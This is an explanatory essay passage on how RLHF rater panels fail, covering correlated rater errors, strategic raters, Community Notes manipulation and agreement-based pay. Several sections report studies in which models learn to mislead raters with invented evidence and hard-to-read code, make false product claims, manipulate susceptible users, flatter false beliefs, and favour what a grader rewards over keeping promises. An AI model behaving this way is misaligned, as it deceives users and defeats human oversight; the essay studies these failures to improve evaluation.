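A rule that responds to disagreement does nothing when every rater makes the same mistake. Suppose a user with a cold asks about paracetamol, and the chatbot states the correct limit but doesn't warn that many cold remedies contain paracetamol too. Five raters check the answer, and each has a 40% chance of missing the flaw. Their chance of disagreeing depends on whether they tend to miss it together:

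| Raters' errors | All five miss the flaw | Raters split | All five catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 91% | 8% |
| Partly shared | 30% | 38% | 32% |
| Fully shared | 40% | 0% | 60% |

If the raters' errors are independent, all five miss the flaw only about 1% of the time (0.4⁵), and a split nearly always reveals it. If the errors are fully shared, for example because all five learned about medicines from the same leaflet, all five miss it 40% of the time. The middle row assumes that 30% of such flaws get past every rater and that each rater independently misses one in seven of the rest. Doubling the panel to ten would still leave that 30% undetected.

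Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, who suspect that strain at work could shift many raters' preferences in the same direction, note that correlation reduces the effective number of raters. If every two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average of n ratings is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, ten raters are worth 2.7 independent raters, and a hundred are worth only 3.3. Checks based on agreement don't help, because raters who share an error agree.

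Some shared errors come from a lack of expertise. Of the DICES conversations that a majority of more than 100 ordinary raters had called safe, specialists called 30% unsafe. Experts can share errors too. For example, second readers of skin biopsies did not correct under-diagnosis. Raters with the same background can also share a blind spot, and a fluent answer can mislead raters with different backgrounds.

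### Answers that persuade the raters

RLHF could increase shared errors, because it rewards whatever raters approve of, including answers that only sound right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small language models. One chose between two answers to each question about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They judged work from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

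| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct answers barely changed. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and spent as long on the later answers as on the earlier ones, so they weren't careless. Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the setting, not just for a few gullible people. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few tests that raters tried.

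The change would hardly have shown up in a disagreement signal. For the middle row, if raters judge independently and all wrong answers are equally convincing, two raters would disagree about a wrong answer 48% of the time before RLHF and 45% afterwards. But a majority of five raters would approve a wrong answer 33% of the time before RLHF and 77% afterwards.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute how much the experiment shows about normal RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR conference's blog track, they report that the reward models for the story task never saw the story. The language model saw only a short opening extract, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore learn to make its answers convincing but not correct. When they supplied the full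 story and used a newer model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the setting with the general reward model and didn't repeat the human ratings.

*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that real raters don't have time to check long documents either, so a reward model that can't see the story is a realistic stand-in. That fairly describes some rating work, but it limits the finding to cases where the judges can't check the facts, such as when raters don't know what is in a cold remedy. The experiment shows what can happen in those cases, not what RLHF does by default.

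Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, found a similar effect with a shopping assistant. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater learned how the purchase turned out. A language model played the raters during training, but 200 people then tried the finished assistants:

| Trained on | Rating after the chat (1–5) | Rating after learning the outcome | Regret rate |
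|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally until they learned whether the product met their needs. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. Adding raters wouldn't have exposed the false claim, because the experiment hid the product details from all of them. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made models more indifferent to the truth, but it tested models from the same project, so it is weak evidence about other training.

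A model can also learn to mislead only the people who are susceptible. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. If the same share of raters is susceptible, a random panel of five has about a 90% chance of including none of them.

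Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. For questions in which the user expressed a false belief, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the endorsing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Having a reward model pick the best of several answers increased agreement with the user on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

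A small shared preference is enough to cause this. If 55% of raters prefer the answer that endorses a mistake, Bradley-Terry training scores that answer 0.2 higher. With full optimisation and a penalty weight of 0.1, a chatbot that started at 50–50 would endorse the mistake 88% of the time. Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that lowers the scores of answers endorsing a mistake by just enough to stop the increase. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and they haven't tested how it affects the rest of a chatbot's behaviour.

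In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model changes its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs. They took early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents that swapped these preferences.

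Each copy was then given a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model also sided with the grader more on coding style as training went on.

This grader was not a panel of people, and the results don't cover models after safety training. But reward models and AI judges learn from human ratings or are checked against them, so they can miss the same errors the raters miss. A model that produces what its grader rewards would then make the errors that raters are least likely to disagree about.

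### Exposing shared errors

Experts can catch flaws that ordinary raters lack the knowledge to see. A pharmacist would probably ask what was in the cold remedy. But experts are expensive, and they can share blind spots, often because they trained in the same way. Wen's programming raters knew Python well and still approved nearly half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF.

A more varied pool of raters helps when an error comes from a shared background, but not when a wrong answer persuades nearly everyone. Shapira and colleagues suggest that someone other than the prompt's writer should rate the responses, since the writer may share a misconception in the prompt, but this advice is still a conjecture.

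Raters should also record a first judgement before they see anyone else's. This prevents one confident person from swaying the others, but each rater can still independently accept the same wrong answer.

A developer can measure shared errors directly by hiding 100 responses with known flaws among the ordinary work and giving each to five raters. If each rater misses 40% of the flaws, and their errors are independent, about one flawed response should get past all five. If 30 do, the raters share errors, and their unanimous approval of other responses deserves less trust. However, the developer can only plant flaws that somebody has already found, and further training may produce new ones, so experts with unlimited time would have to keep adding examples from the latest model.

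When an answer's flaws show only in its consequences, Liang and colleagues suggest giving raters a simulated outcome before they judge it. A rater who reads that the user also took the cold remedy and exceeded the limit is much less likely to approve the answer. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated chains of cause and effect. It also can't show outcomes outside the simulating model's knowledge.

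### Raters who force a split

Once disagreement has consequences, some raters may create it on purpose. Suppose a chatbot refuses any request that at least two of ten raters object to, and an organised group wants it to stop answering questions about contraception. If the group makes up 10% of the rater pool and everyone else approves of the answers, it will force a refusal on 26% of the questions. At 20% of the pool, that rises to 62%. Hiding a real dispute is harder, because nearly all the objectors would have to keep quiet.

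Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to misleading posts, shows how such a rule can fail. Its algorithm models each rating as the sum of four parts: a general average, the rater's leniency, the note's helpfulness, and a term for how well the rater's leaning matches the note's. It publishes a note only if the estimated helpfulness is high and the note doesn't lean strongly to one side, so a note needs support from people who usually disagree.

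Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran this algorithm on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters. When about 12% of the raters consistently marked down helpful notes, the algorithm published no helpful notes. Its filter removes raters who often disagree with its decisions, and this worked while dishonest raters were rare. At about 12%, they had shifted the consensus enough to look normal, and the filter stopped removing them.

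The exact threshold depends on the simulation, and the algorithm also withheld many helpful notes when every rater was honest. Unlike X, a company that hires raters can assign items at random, which keeps a group from choosing its targets. Repeating items won't expose the group, since a determined objector gives the same answer every time. Hidden test items will catch people who object to everything, but not those who misreport on one subject and answer honestly on the rest.

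### Strategic answers and Borda count

Raters can also gain from misreporting when no rule refers to disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count, which ordinary reward-model training follows, gives raters a reason to misreport. In the earlier example, six raters ranked stating the dose (A) first, the crisis line (B) second and a bare refusal (C) last, while four ranked them B, C, A. B came first with an average win rate of 70%, compared with 60% for A.

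If three of the six pretend to prefer the refusal to the crisis line, B's win rate against C falls from 100% to 70%. That lowers B's average to 55%, while A stays at 60% and comes first. The three raters get their favourite by lying about a comparison that doesn't involve it. If raters were instead split 5–5 between A and B, and each ranked the other side's favourite last, all three responses would tie at 50%, and the refusal could win by chance although nobody ranked it first.

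A contractor who sees scattered pairs of responses and doesn't know how others will vote has little reason or opportunity to misreport. The risk is greater in public consultations on chatbot behaviour, where people take part because they care about the result.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied what would make honesty every rater's best choice. They proved that existing methods for combining diverse preferences, including MaxMin-RLHF, don't achieve this. With one of these methods, a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, ruin the result by feigning a strong preference about something no rater cares about.

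They also prove that preventing all manipulation can leave raters much worse off. A method that no rater can manipulate must, in effect, either always follow one fixed rater or choose between two fixed options. With k raters, their average benefit can then be as low as 1/k of the best possible, or a tenth with ten raters. This is a worst case, and raters with similar aims would lose much less.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof. It estimates how much each rater values each feature of a response, such as stating a dose, and takes the median across raters. If five raters value a feature at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the last one reports 100 instead, the mean rises from 3 to 22 but the median stays at 3. The method then allows for estimation error by choosing the behaviour that does best under the least favourable plausible values. The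 possible gain from lying shrinks as each rater judges more examples, and halving it takes about four times as many examples.

The guarantees hold only if each rater judges a wide range of responses and the chatbot's behaviour can vary freely on each feature. Most preference datasets have too few ratings per person to meet the first condition. Taking the median also creates a safety problem, because it discounts a sincere minority as much as a dishonest one. If nine raters see no danger in an answer and the tenth knows that it could kill someone, the median rating is still "no danger". A developer could use the median to decide what the chatbot normally does, and separately have someone check any objection that names a specific risk. A reviewer would then spend time on false objections, but they wouldn't change the chatbot's behaviour.

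### Pay that rewards guessing the majority

Honest raters may also hide their disagreement if disagreeing costs them money. Crowdsourcing companies often can't tell whether an answer is right, so some pay schemes reward agreement instead. *Learning to Incentivize* (2016) defines two such bonuses, one for matching a randomly chosen co-worker and one for matching the majority of the others. *On Cost-Effective Incentive Mechanisms in Microtask Crowdsourcing* (2013) analyses a stricter scheme that pays only the workers who gave the majority answer, and notes that each worker will then consider what the others do.

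Suppose a rater comparing two responses to the paracetamol question prefers Response B but expects 60% of colleagues to choose A. With a 10-cent bonus for matching one random colleague, choosing A earns 6 cents on average and choosing B earns 4. With the same bonus for matching the majority of nine colleagues, A earns 7.3 cents and B earns 2.7. If everyone who prefers B reasons this way, a real 70–30 split is recorded as a unanimous vote for A, and no reward model could recover the dissent from those votes.

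Paying raters for agreement also discourages them from using knowledge that others lack. If only one rater knows that cold remedies contain paracetamol, that rater would lose money by saying so. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2018) describes an analysis showing that, under a general form of this pay, workers at best report the answer that is correct according to the understanding they share.

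An experiment on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk shows that pay can change the variety of answers a requester sees. In *Tuning the Diversity of Open-Ended Responses from the Crowd* (2014), 111 workers described images by proposing a new answer, voting for an existing one or abstaining. When a proposal paid 20 cents and a vote paid 4, proposals made up 39 of 100 responses, and each image received five to ten answers. With the two rates reversed, 13 of 92 responses were proposals. As the pay for votes rose, workers eventually converged on one answer for each image.

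The experiment paid people for voting, not for matching the majority, and describing an image isn't a moral judgement. The result therefore supports the general worry but doesn't show how much disagreement RLHF projects lose. A developer could measure the loss by paying one random group of raters a flat rate and another for agreement, then comparing how often raters within each group disagree on the same items. Raters face the same pressure without a bonus if a contractor dismisses people who often disagree with their colleagues.

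Paying raters more for matching on a rare answer can reward agreement without rewarding conformity. Suppose 70% of past raters chose A and 30% chose B, and the bonus for a match is 3 cents divided by the answer's past share. Matching on A then pays 4.3 cents and matching on B pays 10. A rater who honestly favors B but expects 60% of colleagues to choose A would earn an average of 4 cents for answering B, compared with 2.6 cents for answering A.

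This works only if raters who prefer B expect it to be more common now than in the past. A rater who thinks few others share their view would still do better by hiding it. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), which studies payments based on comparing people's reports, also assumes that people don't collude and take part only once. Raters on a long contract can talk to one another, and a group that agreed to choose the rare answer every time would collect the larger bonus.

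A flat rate is simpler and removes the reason to guess the majority, but it also pays people who click without reading. Developers can add a bonus for correct answers on hidden, clear-cut test items, which rewards attention without rewarding any particular answer on contested items. They would have to choose the test items carefully, because if the set includes the paracetamol question with Response A marked as correct, raters who prefer B will learn to answer A for the bonus, and their disagreement will be hidden.
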